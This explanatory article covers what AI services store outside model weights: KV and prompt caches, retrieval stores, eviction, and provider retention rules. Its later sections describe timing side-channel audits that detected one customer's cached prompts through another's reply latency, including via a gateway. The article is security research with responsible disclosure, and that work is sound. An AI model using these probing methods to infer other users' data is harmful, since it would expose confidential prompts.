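# Prompt caches, shared KV caches and retrieval stores: what an AI system keeps outside its weights

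## What can an AI service remember if its weights never change?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one. Its maker trains it on an enormous body of writing, which sets the values of billions of numbers called weights. After training, the weights stay the same, no matter what users type or how many questions the model answers.

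But people use a model through a service, which also includes the servers it runs on, the databases next to it and the software that puts each prompt together. The service keeps information between requests, which may include intermediate calculations it would otherwise repeat, notes about a customer, answers it has already given or web search results. Engineers added most of these stores to save time and money or to make assistants more useful. As a side effect, one person's text can change what another person receives, or at least how quickly they receive it.

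### How a model answers a prompt

The text a user types is only part of what the model receives. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, that text can follow a hidden system message, definitions of the tools the model can call, instructions from the application's developer, and the conversation so far. Software joins all of this into one prompt and splits it into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words.

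The model then works in two stages, described in *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026). During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, computing each from everything before it.

Attention is the part of that calculation that connects a token to the earlier ones. In each of the model's layers, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of the token in hand with the keys of the tokens up to and including it, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Take the unfinished sentence "The trophy fell off the shelf because it". Suppose that "it" scores 2 against "trophy", 0 against "shelf" and very low against everything else. The shares come out at about 88% and 12%, so what "it" takes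 in is mostly the value of "trophy". In the notation of Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*:

Q = H·W_Q, K = H·W_K, V = H·W_V

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d_k + M)

H has one row of numbers per token, the three W matrices are part of the fixed weights, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax function turns scores into the shares in A, and multiplying A by V gives the mixture. The causal mask M sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's share zero.

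Because of the mask, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server writing an answer can therefore keep the keys and values it has already computed and compute new ones only for the newest token. These stored keys and values are called the KV cache. Without this cache, the server would have to reprocess the entire text for every token it generated.

If two prompts open with the same thousand tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same too, whoever sent the prompts. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a paper on leaks between customers, calls the calculation "expensive but deterministic". So a provider can keep the keys and values after the first request ends and reuse them for the next prompt with the same opening. A KV cache kept this way is a prompt cache. If two prompts differ at the first token, the server can reuse nothing, since every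 later key and value depends on that token.

Providers cache prompts because it makes responses faster and cheaper. Prefill takes longer for longer prompts, and users notice it as time to first token, the delay before the answer begins. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, which dates from the Claude 3.5 generation of models, gives the example of a user chatting about a 100,000-token book. Caching cut the time to first token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 and the cost by 90%. More recently, OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* put the savings at up to 80% of the delay and up to 90% of the cost of input. These are best cases from companies selling the feature, but savings of this size explain why caching is now routine.

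### What "stateless" means, and what it leaves out

After a model answers, the server discards the model's working representation of the text, which is why Jeong calls such models stateless. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses the word more strictly for models, to mean only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

A chat assistant appears to remember a conversation largely because the earlier messages are resent with each new one. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless", and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. A model that receives only the word "Orange" can't tell that a joke is under way, so the developer has to send "Knock knock" and "Who's there?" again with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, does the same on a larger scale. According to its *prompt caching* guide, the program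 resends its instructions, the project's background, and all earlier messages and tool results with every new message. In a conversation of twenty 200-token messages, the last prompt holds 4,000 tokens, of which the servers have already processed 3,800. This repetition is why a prompt cache pays for itself so quickly.

Lin separates three places where information can sit. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data. The context is everything in the current prompt, which the model can use only while it remains there. External memory consists of logs, user profiles, document collections and search indexes that the product keeps outside the model, and the product's software determines when to copy them into prompts. Some people who confuse these wrongly believe that the assistant learns from every chat, while others have heard that the model is stateless and wrongly assume that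 the product retains nothing either.

Fixed weights are a design choice. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research designs that update some of a model's parameters while it runs, including one called Titans. In current products, by Lin's account, the weights are frozen once training ends. A system with frozen weights can still carry information from one session to the next. Jeong left the weights of GPT-2, an old and small model, unchanged and trained an add-on that writes to a separate memory bank after each turn and reads from it later. Over 30 sessions, three of his six versions reached retained-memory scores of 7% to 18% at the standard memory size, while the other three stayed below 0.4%. These are poor results for a memory system, but whatever it retained between sessions was stored outside GPT-2's weights.

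An AI system as a whole is stateless only if its later episodes (bounded tasks or conversations) do not depend on the content of earlier ones. Whether a service meets that standard depends on the stores it keeps outside the model's weights.

### Four kinds of store, and the logs

When a paralegal uploads a long contract and asks ten questions about it, all ten prompts begin with the same text. The provider computes the contract's keys and values once, stores them in a prompt cache and reuses them for the other nine questions. Zhoubian and colleagues class the KV cache as short-term memory, a by-product of computation rather than a separate storage module. That fits a cache that the server deletes when the answer ends, but a cache that the provider keeps for an hour and checks new prompts against functions as a store.

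When a customer writes to a phone company's support assistant, the software searches the customer's earlier complaints, picks the most relevant and pastes them into the prompt. The database it searches is called a retrieval store. The search usually runs on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A complaint about "no signal" can therefore turn up when the customer writes "my phone is dead at home". OpenAI describes this kind of search, over chunks of text in a database, as one of the common ways for a custom assistant to fetch data.

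A semantic cache stores finished answers and also uses embeddings to find them. For example, one shopper asks a shoe shop's assistant whether she can return boots she has worn once, and an hour later another asks about the returns policy for worn shoes. If the embeddings of the two questions are similar enough, the software sends back the first answer, possibly without running the language model.

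A service may also keep a tool-result cache. Many assistants can call tools, which are outside functions such as a web search or a timetable lookup. If two travellers ask about morning trains to Lyon within a minute of each other, the service may run the lookup once and use the result for both.

Logs are a fifth place where a service keeps data. The company records prompts, answers and usage to send bills, trace faults and catch abuse. Unlike a retrieval store, a log does not by itself feed anything into later answers. But staff can read it, and the company may train a future model on it, so old conversations can end up in that model's weights. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organization running an AI will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that such policies treat logging, storage and reuse as a single risk of generative AI in general,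 when products differ on each.

### Stores that change the answer, and a store that changes the wait

The most important difference among these stores is that retrieval stores, semantic caches and tool-result caches put content into a later prompt or answer, while an exact-match prompt cache adds no new content. If the phone company's database holds a wrong note about a customer, the assistant may repeat it to her. The prompt cache only supplies numbers that the server would otherwise recompute from the same tokens, so in principle it changes only speed and price.

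Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for developers says that the response is identical to the one a customer would get without caching, and Microsoft's *prompt caching* page also says that caching does not affect the content of the output. OpenAI is a little more careful, saying that caching does not change how the model generates its answer but that two identical requests may still produce different answers. They can differ because a model normally picks each token partly by chance. It is therefore more accurate to say that every possible answer should be as likely with a cache hit (a request whose opening the cache already holds) as with a cache miss. The vendors are describing their own products, but the arithmetic of attention gives an independent reason to believe them.

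*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) sets out the conditions under which a server could hide its cache hits completely. One is that its GPU routines return the same numbers whatever other requests they process at the same time. Ordinary routines do not guarantee this, so tiny rounding differences can arise and may occasionally change which token is chosen.

Caching can leak information through response speed even when the words of the reply stay the same. A sender who gets a fast reply can infer that somebody recently sent the same text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the gap in time to first token between hits and misses widened as the shared opening grew longer, and faded under heavy load, when queueing delays far exceeded the time saved. OpenAI's guide recommends that developers give each of their customers a separate cache key, partly to stop people from submitting candidate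 prompts and watching for hits.

### Four questions for any store

Lin suggests asking where a product stores data, who can access each layer, and what policies govern retention and reuse. Adapted to a single store, the questions become what it holds, how long it keeps it, and who can reach it. Sun and Xiao's work adds a fourth, which is what outward sign reveals the contents. A prompt cache looks very safe judged by access alone, because no customer can open it and read it, but such a sign can still reveal what it holds.

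| Store | What it holds | How long | Who can reach it | By what sign its contents show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Keys and values for the openings of recent prompts | About five minutes to a day | Requests from the same workspace or organization, on the main commercial services | A faster first token, a lower price, a count of cached tokens |
| Retrieval store | Documents, notes, past conversations | Until someone deletes them or a time limit runs out | Whoever the operator's search rules admit | Text or facts from it in a later answer |
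| Semantic cache | Finished answers | As long as the operator chooses | Anyone within its scope who asks a similar question | A very quick answer, or one that fits a slightly different question |
| Tool-result cache | Output of searches, web fetches and function calls | As long as the operator chooses, often briefly | Later calls that match the earlier one | A quick result, or a stale one |
| Logs | Prompts, answers, usage records | Whatever the retention policy allows | Staff, and anyone who can compel the company to hand them over | Usually none that a user can see |

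Most of the entries depend on how an operator sets things up, and two companies running the same software can give quite different answers.

### Non-interference

A careful designer would want the service to have the property that computer security calls non-interference. Informally, this means that nothing one person observes depends on another person's data.

Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same firm and use the same in-house assistant. Ana, in the legal department, pastes in a long draft merger agreement and asks for a summary. Ben, in sales, has a copy of the draft and wonders whether anyone is seriously working on it. He pastes it in too and notes how quickly the answer starts.

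In one version of that morning, Ana pasted the merger agreement. In the other, she pasted a different document of the same length that nobody else has, and everything else happened as before. Non-interference holds between Ana and Ben if every outcome Ben might see is exactly as likely in both versions. This definition follows Sun and Xiao, who count everything Ben can observe: when each token arrives, its text, the usage figures, the bill, and any refusal. They include his later requests as well as the one containing the agreement.

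The definition uses distributions because reply times vary, and one quick answer might only mean that the servers were quiet. But if quick answers are more likely when Ana has used the agreement, they give Ben information, even if a busy server makes the difference hard to see. He learns that somebody else has been using a text he already had, and in a merger that fact may be the whole secret, even though he hasn't read anything Ana wrote.

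A retrieval store that gave Ana's notes to Ben would fail the same test far more obviously. A store that used her notes only in her own sessions could pass the test with Ben and still hold years of information about her. To find out whether a service is stateless, one has to repeat the comparison of the two mornings with Ana's own next session in place of Ben's.

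## How does a prompt cache work, and how long does it keep a prompt?

The keys and values computed for Ana's merger agreement can speed up a later request only if a server still holds them and the later prompt matches them. How long the server holds them depends on the provider's rules, the amount of memory and the traffic that day. The way attention works determines what counts as a match.

### Why a match has to start at the first token

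A model computes the keys and values in each layer from the output of the layer below. In the lowest layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention in that layer mixes in the values of earlier tokens, so from the second layer up, a token's key and value also depend on everything that came before. A causal mask in every layer stops tokens from attending to later ones, so changing a word affects only the keys and values from that point on.

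Suppose a shop's software pastes a 3,000-token price list into each prompt after the customer's name. The list is the same every time, but the server can't reuse its computation because the text before the list differs. If the list comes first and the name after it, the server computes the list once. Cutting old text from a long conversation causes the same problem, because the remaining text no longer has the same text before it. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software that stores KV caches outside the GPU, reports that this common practice can halve the share of tokens found in the cache.

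### Blocks and chained hashes

vLLM is an open-source program for running language models on one's own servers. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, it divides each prompt into blocks with a fixed number of tokens and caches only full blocks. The default is 16 tokens. For each block it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice differs whenever the underlying data differ. *Governing the KV Cache* writes the scheme as follows, where H is the hash function:

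h_0 = H(tokens of block 0)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j)

Each block's fingerprint includes the previous block's fingerprint, so it depends on all the text up to that point. For example, two leases might contain the same sixteen-token clause about repairs but name different landlords on page one. The clause's keys and values differ between the leases because they depend on the landlord's name. Chaining gives the clause a different fingerprint in each lease, whereas a fingerprint of the clause alone would be the same in both.

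When a new prompt arrives, the server computes the fingerprints in order and looks each one up in a table. It stops at the first one it can't find, reuses every block before that point and computes the rest.

A 1,000-token prompt fills 62 blocks, covering 992 tokens, and the last eight tokens aren't cached. If someone then sends the same prompt with only token 500 changed, the change falls in the 32nd block, which covers tokens 497 to 512. The first 31 blocks still match, so the server reuses the keys and values for 496 tokens. It has to recompute them for the other 504, even though all but one of those tokens are unchanged and in the same positions.

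*Governing the KV Cache* measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token without a cache hit and 32.8 milliseconds with one, using a seven-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 GPU and a shared opening of 2,119 tokens.

The cache is reliable only if different texts always get different fingerprints. Otherwise, one customer's request could run on numbers computed from another customer's text. Older versions of vLLM did not guarantee that fingerprints would differ. Since version 0.11, the default has been SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, though operators can still choose a faster, weaker one. vLLM's documentation warns that the weaker functions could in theory leak private information between customers. The fingerprint can also include a salt, an extra value that keeps groups of users from matching each other's entries.

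vLLM caches the model's answers as well as the prompts. As the model writes, each block that fills up gets a fingerprint and becomes available to later requests. Anthropic stores only the content of the request, so an answer enters the cache when the developer sends it back as part of the next prompt.

### SGLang's radix tree

*SGLang* (2023) introduced another open-source server, which keeps its cache in a radix tree, a structure that groups sequences by their shared beginnings. In the paper's example, a first chat adds a single branch containing the application's instructions, the user's greeting and the model's reply. When a second chat starts with the same instructions, the server splits the branch where the instructions end and puts the rest of each conversation on its own branch below that point. A later request that has nothing in common with either chat gets a new branch from the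 root.

The server looks up a prompt by following the tree down from the root until the tokens stop matching. SGLang stores tokens individually, so a match can end at any token. In the 1,000-token example, it would reuse 499 tokens where vLLM reuses 496. The time saved is trivial, but *Governing the KV Cache* points out that the tree gives a more precise signal to anyone probing the cache from outside, because match lengths are exact to the token.

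SGLang can also use the cache to order waiting requests, running those with the longest cached match first to raise the hit rate. According to the paper, this can starve some requests, so a cache can lengthen a person's wait before the server begins to process the prompt.

### What the server deletes when memory fills up

Both programs evict (delete) whatever has gone unused longest, a rule called LRU ("least recently used"). The server counts the running requests that need each piece of cache, and it can't evict a piece whose count is above zero.

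When a request finishes, vLLM moves its blocks to a queue of free blocks, unless another request is using them. The server may overwrite blocks in this queue, but until it does, their contents and fingerprints stay in place and a new prompt can still match them. vLLM puts the end of a prompt in the queue ahead of its beginning, so that the end is overwritten first, because more later prompts will share the opening than the whole text. SGLang evicts the outermost branches of its tree first, and according to an older version of vLLM's documentation, vLLM's order has the same effect.

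According to an answer on vLLM's forum, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, operators cannot set a time limit on cached blocks, and vLLM removes them only when the cache is full and a new request needs the space. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that commonly used prompt openings stay in the cache indefinitely, and that vLLM has had prefix caching on by default since version 0.6.0. A confidential prompt sent to a quiet server on Friday evening could still be in memory on Monday morning, though a busy server may drop it within minutes. In SGLang, running requests and the cache share the same memory, and when enough requests are waiting, SGLang clears the whole cache to make room for them.

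Liu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *When Fancy Eviction Fails*, studied how cached text is reused. They collected records covering more than 20 billion tokens from two public services and looked closely at one where most of the traffic came from automated agents. Half of the sessions with more than one turn ended within 55 seconds, and about 1% ran longer than four hours. At least 53% of blocks were never reused, and most of those that were had their first and last use less than 30 minutes apart. Application instructions lasted longer. They made up only 4.7% of the distinct blocks but 18.4% of all accesses, and the longest-lived 1% remained in use for more than three and a half days.

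These figures measure how long cached text stays useful, but a server with plenty of memory will keep it much longer. Over half of the text this service cached was never sent again, and the server would remove it only when it needed the memory.

Liu, Yu and Yang also simulated 14 eviction rules on the records. Most of the elaborate ones did no better than LRU, and rules that favour frequently used blocks did far worse, because a high count mostly shows that a conversation has been going on for a while. A hypothetical rule using knowledge of future requests did much better than all of them, so there is room for improvement. For large stores, the researchers recommend evicting whole sessions at a time, which lowers efficiency only slightly and reduces bookkeeping.

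### How big the stored state is, and how much it reveals

The KV cache is far larger than the text it comes from. AWS's *KV Cache Quantization* gives the formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key/value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 at the front is there because each token has both a key and a value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation, and the head dimension is the length of the key in each head. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key/value heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its head dimension is 128, and each stored number normally takes two bytes. So one token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The same figure appears in docs.rs' *kv-cache-size 0.1.1*, the documentation of a small code library for this calculation. A prompt of 5,000 tokens, roughly the length of a magazine feature, needs 625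 MiB.

The cache is some 60,000 times larger than the text itself. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. At that rate, 5,000 tokens take up 85,000 bits, or about 10.6 kB.

The cache takes up more bytes than the text, but it holds no more information about what the user wrote, since anyone with the tokens and the weights can compute the keys and values again. The server keeps them because computing them takes time.

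OpenAI says its cache stores key and value tensors (large arrays of numbers), not the tokens themselves. This gives some protection against a thief who has only the tensors. But in a model built like Llama, a token's key in the lowest layer depends only on the token and its position. Someone who also has the weights could compute that key for all 128,000 possible tokens at each position and see which one matches. The provider always has the weights, so it can read a cached prompt about as easily as a saved one.

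What the cache does add is the fact that somebody sent the text recently, which was all that Ben needed.

### Moving the cache off the GPU

At 128 KiB per token, the cache fills GPU memory quickly. Liu, Yao and colleagues collected usage figures that operators had chosen to share, and found that the amount of cached data that did not fit in GPU memory was growing each week. Their software, LMCache, copies keys and values from vLLM or SGLang to the machine's ordinary memory, its local disk, a remote disk or Redis, a database that other machines can reach. When a matching prompt arrives, LMCache copies them back.

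Copying a cache saves time only if it is faster than recomputing it, and the copying speed depends heavily on the size of the pieces sent. In one test that the LMCache paper cites, two machines with eight fast network cards exchanged data at 4 gigabytes a second in 64 KB pieces and at 49 gigabytes a second in 16 MB pieces. At those speeds, the 625 MiB from the Llama example would take about 164 milliseconds in the small pieces and about 13 milliseconds in the large ones. vLLM's memory pages are small, so LMCache bundles them into larger chunks before sending them.

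When the cache is stored outside the GPU, a conversation handled by one machine can speed up a request on another. Mooncake, the system behind the Chinese chat assistant Kimi, pools the spare memory and solid-state disks of a cluster of GPU machines into one store. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Mooncake* that this let Kimi handle 75% more requests under real workloads. Liu, Yu and Yang simulated shared pools of 0.25 to 12 TiB, compared with 24 to 120 GiB for the memory of a single GPU. With the model they used, one TiB holds the keys and values of about 11 million tokens.

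Under the same traffic, a prompt survives longer in a larger pool because the pool fills up more slowly. Operators can also override the eviction rule. LMCache lets them pin chosen entries so they aren't evicted, a feature that a financial company requested in early 2025 for documents its staff opened often. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with one that learns from live traffic which blocks to keep, partly because a miss in a shared pool also adds network time. An operator using a learned rule could hardly tell a customer in advance how long a given prompt will last.

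### What the providers promise

Customers of a commercial service don't see how the cache works, only the documented rules, which differ between services in important ways. The table compares the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with vLLM's defaults.

| Service, and date of the rules | Shortest prompt it caches | Lifetime | Who shares entries | Where the tensors sit | Price compared with ordinary input |
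|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later (November 2026) | 1,024 tokens | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours if the developer asks | One organization, within one region | Possibly in encrypted storage on the GPU machines, for up to 24 hours | Writes 1.25× or 2.5×; reads 0.1×, or 0.05× on four recent models |
| OpenAI, earlier models (November 2026) | Depends on the request's settings | 5 to 10 idle minutes, at most an hour; or up to 24 hours | One organization, within one region | Memory, or encrypted storage on the GPU machines | Reads at a discount that varies by model |
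| Anthropic (November 2026) | 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by each use | One workspace; the whole organization for the Claude services that Google and Amazon Bedrock run | Memory | Writes 1.25× or 2×; reads 0.1×, and as low as 0.025× on some models |
| Microsoft Azure (May 2026) | 1,024 tokens | 5 to 10 idle minutes, at most an hour; or up to 24 hours | One Azure subscription | Memory, with overflow to storage on the GPU machines | Reads at a discount, up to 100% on provisioned capacity |
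| vLLM on an operator's own servers (version 0.11 on) | One full block, 16 tokens by default | Until another request needs the memory | Everyone who uses the server, unless the operator adds salts | GPU memory | None |

The column on sharing is based on the companies' own statements, and outside researchers have found some providers sharing caches more widely than customers would expect. Companies that host open models are hard to check by reading code. Fireworks AI and Together AI, for example, run their prefix caches in closed-source software, according to Liu, Yao and colleagues.

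Commercial caches also match more coarsely than vLLM does. Anthropic writes an entry only at points the developer marks, or at the end of the prompt if the developer chooses automatic caching, and one fingerprint covers everything up to the mark. On the next request it looks for that fingerprint and then for earlier entries, checking at most 20 positions back from each mark. Anthropic warns in its guide against placing the mark after a line that contains the current time. The fingerprint then changes with every request, so the customer pays to write a new entry each time and never reads one, even though the long instructions above that line have not changed. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on also use marks, by default at the end of the latest message, while its older models cached at regular intervals.

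Prices give customers a reason to keep text in the cache for longer. At OpenAI's usual rates, writing a prompt's opening to the cache for 30 minutes and reading it once costs 1.35 times the ordinary price of sending it, while sending it twice without a cache costs 2 times that price. Writing it for 12 hours costs 2.5 times the ordinary price, so the longer cache saves money from the third use. At Anthropic, each use restarts the time limit at no extra charge, so a company whose assistant gets a question every four minutes can keep its instructions in a "five-minute" cache all day.

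The cache lifetime in a price list is also separate from how long the server keeps the tensors. OpenAI says that its minimum lifetime determines whether a customer gets the lower price, but that it doesn't guarantee the server will reuse stored tensors or answer faster. Its caches are stored on individual machines, and above roughly 15 requests a minute, some traffic goes to other machines. Several copies of a popular prompt opening may then exist, each of which disappears at a different time. The bill may therefore show a cache hit when the server had to compute everything again.

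### From minutes to a day

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), which announced the feature that October, said that the company typically cleared caches after 5 to 10 minutes without use and always within an hour of the last use. Reads cost half the normal price. By November 2026 the lowest read price was 5% of the normal one, and OpenAI had replaced the one-hour maximum with a minimum for new models, so that cached prompts for GPT-5.6 and later stay eligible for reuse for at least 30 minutes. OpenAI says that it may keep entries longer than the minimum a developer requests, and that choosing 12 hours sets no deadline for deletion. The only upper limit it gives is 24 hours, for tensors in storage on the GPU machines.

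Azure, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, has also moved toward keeping prompts longer. Under its May 2026 rules, GPT-5.4 and older models use the short in-memory setting unless the customer asks for 24 hours. Newer models default to 24 hours and no longer offer the short setting.

Longer retention is useful to the people paying for it. A lawyer who returns to the same contract after lunch would miss a five-minute cache but hit a 12-hour one. Longer retention also extends the time in which a prompt can affect someone else's request or be detected through it. On a given server, Ben could notice Ana's agreement for a working day or more, instead of a few minutes.

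Customers have only a few ways to shorten the time a prompt stays cached. On OpenAI's older models, those with a zero-data-retention agreement get the short in-memory setting by default. A developer using GPT-5.6 or later can switch to explicit caching and mark nothing to be cached, so the request neither reads from the cache nor writes to it. Azure offers no way to opt out. OpenAI does not let customers clear the cache by hand, so a developer who sends a password by mistake has to wait for the entry to expire.

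## How did researchers find out that commercial APIs shared caches between customers?

Researchers found shared caches by timing replies, since customers can't see inside a provider's servers. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues timed replies from 17 companies that sell access to models through an API, the channel one program uses to send requests to another (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a text from one account, then the same text from a second account. If the second reply started sooner than a reply to a new text would, the two accounts shared a cache.

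Caching was only just becoming an advertised feature. In an earlier write-up of the work, a Stanford student project, Gu notes that Anthropic officially released prompt caching in August 2024, and OpenAI launched its version in October, during the audits.

### Random letters and 500 timings

Each prompt was a string of random letters, 5,000 tokens long, so nobody else would have sent the same one. Even if the researchers had used only the 26 lower-case letters, the chance that two prompts would share their first 16 letters would be less than one in 10²². Any cache hit therefore had to come from a prompt the researchers had sent, and the audit revealed nothing about real customers.

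The researchers timed responses under two conditions. In the first, they sent a new random prompt, which was bound to miss the cache. In the second, an account playing the victim sent a random prompt, and an account playing the attacker then sent one that shared its first 95%, or 4,750 tokens, but ended differently. A service that stored only whole requests with their finished answers would find no match for the attacker's prompt, so a faster reply points to reuse of the shared opening. The researchers collected 250 timings under each condition.

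The researchers then repeated the comparison, first with one user as both victim and attacker. If that test showed caching, they tried two users in one organization, and after that two users in different organizations. If the test shows caching between organizations, anyone who can open an account can check whether a text is in the cache. The same-user test served as a control, because if a user's own repeated prompt is no faster, the test can't show anything about other people's prompts.

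### How big a gap counts as evidence

Since a single quick reply proves very little, Gu and colleagues compared whole sets of timings with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Pick any moment after sending, such as 400 milliseconds. Work out what share of the possible hits had been answered by then, subtract the share of the certain misses, and repeat for every other moment. The test uses the largest gap it finds:

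D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of possible hits answered within time t, and F_miss(t) is the same for the misses. If caching makes no difference, both sets of timings come from the same distribution and D is usually small. The probability of getting a gap at least that large by luck is roughly

p ≈ exp(−2D² · nm / (n + m))

where n and m are the numbers of timings in the two sets. With 250 in each, nm / (n + m) is 62,500 / 500 = 125, so p ≈ exp(−250 · D²).

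The researchers claimed caching only if p fell below 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The natural logarithm of 10⁸ is 18.42, so D² had to reach 18.42 / 250 = 0.0737, which makes the gap D about 0.27. For example, if 100 of the 250 requests that were sure to miss had been answered within 400 milliseconds, at least 168 of the requests that might hit would have had to be answered in that time. The researchers also corrected the threshold for the audit's many tests, which raised the required gap to about 0.28.

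Many fields accept a p-value of 0.05. At that level, testing 17 companies that had no cache would produce 0.85 false accusations on average, before counting the further tests between users and organizations. The stricter threshold makes a false accusation extremely unlikely, but it also means the audit can miss quite a lot of real sharing.

### Seven providers with a cache open to everyone

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. They found that accounts in different organizations shared a cache at seven of the eight, including OpenAI and Fireworks AI.

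At OpenAI, all customers shared a cache for an embedding model, but the cache for the chat model was shared only within an organization. Ben, who works at the same firm as Ana, could in principle have tested whether a colleague had pasted the merger agreement into a chat prompt. Someone at another company with a copy of the agreement could only have tested whether anybody had recently run it through the embedding model, which companies do with documents they load into a retrieval store.

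The audit used average precision to measure how well the speed of a single reply distinguished cache hits from misses, and the score was near 0.8. The calculation sorts an equal mix of hits and misses from fastest to slowest. At each hit, it finds the share of replies so far that are hits, then averages those shares. Random sorting would score about 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. A fast reply was therefore decent evidence that somebody had already sent the text, but a snoop relying on a single reply would often have been wrong.

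Repeating the probe is of limited help because the snoop's own request puts the text in the cache, so a second attempt from the same account may hit that entry. The researchers avoided this by using a new random text for every timing. A snoop who cares about one particular contract can't do this, and may get only one clean reading before having to wait for the entry to disappear.

### What the timings revealed about a model

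The audit also revealed an unpublished detail about OpenAI's embedding model. In some embedding models, every token attends to the tokens on both sides of it, so changing the last 5% of a prompt alters the calculation for everything before it and a server can't reuse earlier work. OpenAI's model answered faster even when the endings differed, which is only possible with a causal mask like a chat model's. Gu and colleagues took this as evidence that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the same general design as the GPT models. The leak probably did OpenAI little harm, but it shows that a cache can leak information about the provider as well as its customers.

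The researchers also noticed that embeddings differed slightly when the text had been cached. Such rounding differences rarely change a chat model's words, but an embedding model returns the numbers themselves. The differences are too small to affect document search, though they mean that the vendors' assurance of identical output holds for embeddings only up to rounding.

### Disclosure and fixes

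In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers where they had found caching, and gave them 60 days before publication. By the time the paper came out in February 2025, at least five providers had made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation.

Under its published rules, Fireworks now keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared service "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks". Customers who rent a dedicated deployment still get one cache for all its requests by default. If they run an app on it, the app's users share that cache unless the developer sends an isolation key with each request. Fireworks describes the remaining risk of timing attacks as minor.

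A year after the first audit, Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Fireworks and Groq, another company that hosts models. Fahey sent direct requests from separate accounts between November 12 and December 8, 2025, and found no sign of a shared cache at any of the three. This supports Fireworks' claim to have fixed the problem. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because Fahey tested the chat model GPT-4o mini, whereas the global sharing in 2024 involved an embedding model.

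### A gateway puts the customers back together

Fahey was mainly interested in OpenRouter, a gateway that lets customers reach many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter normally forwards customers' requests to the provider under its own credential, so unrelated OpenRouter customers look like one organization to OpenAI. OpenAI keeps caches separate between organizations, but that does not separate these customers from each other.

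Fahey's method was close to Gu and colleagues'. Each prompt was 4,096 random letters, and the probe repeated the first 3,891 letters of the victim's prompt. Fahey tested six configurations for each provider, varying whether the victim and attacker shared an account and whether the request went directly to the provider, through OpenRouter on its shared credential, or through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. For each configuration, Fahey collected 250 pairs of a miss and a possible hit, alternating between the two so that a busy period at the provider would affect both.

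Some providers also report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache. Fahey therefore counted a cache as detected if either the timing p-value was below 10⁻⁸ or the reported cached tokens covered over 90% of the expected opening in more than half of the primed requests. The results for two different accounts were as follows.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's shared credential | Customer's own key through OpenRouter |
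|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No cached tokens reported; p = 0.008 | Full-length hits in every request that reported a count; p = 0.002 | No cached tokens reported; p = 0.69 |
| Fireworks | p = 0.61 | p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | p = 0.61 |
| OpenAI | No cached tokens reported; p = 0.69 | Full-length hits in 4.8% of requests; p = 0.61 | No cached tokens reported; p = 0.16 |

The evidence of cache sharing is strong for both Groq and Fireworks. Groq's token counts showed that one customer's cached prompts were used for another's requests, and Fireworks' timings easily passed the strict test. In both cases the sharing stopped when customers supplied their own keys, which fits Fahey's explanation that the shared credential caused it.

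Fahey concludes that all three providers showed detectable sharing through OpenRouter, but by the paper's own rule the OpenAI result is negative. The OpenAI figure of 4.8% is far below the required half of requests, and the timing test found no sign of sharing. Replies to possible hits were slower on average than replies to misses (0.86 seconds against 0.57).

The 4.8% still matters. If it refers to all 250 pairs, it is 12 requests, and a match thousands of random letters long doesn't happen by accident. Unless the count or the test program was faulty, some requests did match cache entries created by other customers. The two requests in a pair may often have reached different OpenAI machines, and OpenRouter may also spread its traffic over several credentials. Either would make sharing rare without preventing it. The fair reading is that CacheProbe demonstrated sharing for two of the providers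 and found limited evidence of it for OpenAI.

When one account repeated its own prompt directly to Groq, the timing test found a difference with p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which counts as a detection. But cache hits averaged 0.77 seconds and misses 0.46, so the cache appeared to slow replies down. Without the token counts, which confirmed that caching was working, researchers could not have interpreted this difference.

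Fahey contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code. Fahey sent an invitation and got no response.

### Following a request to the provider

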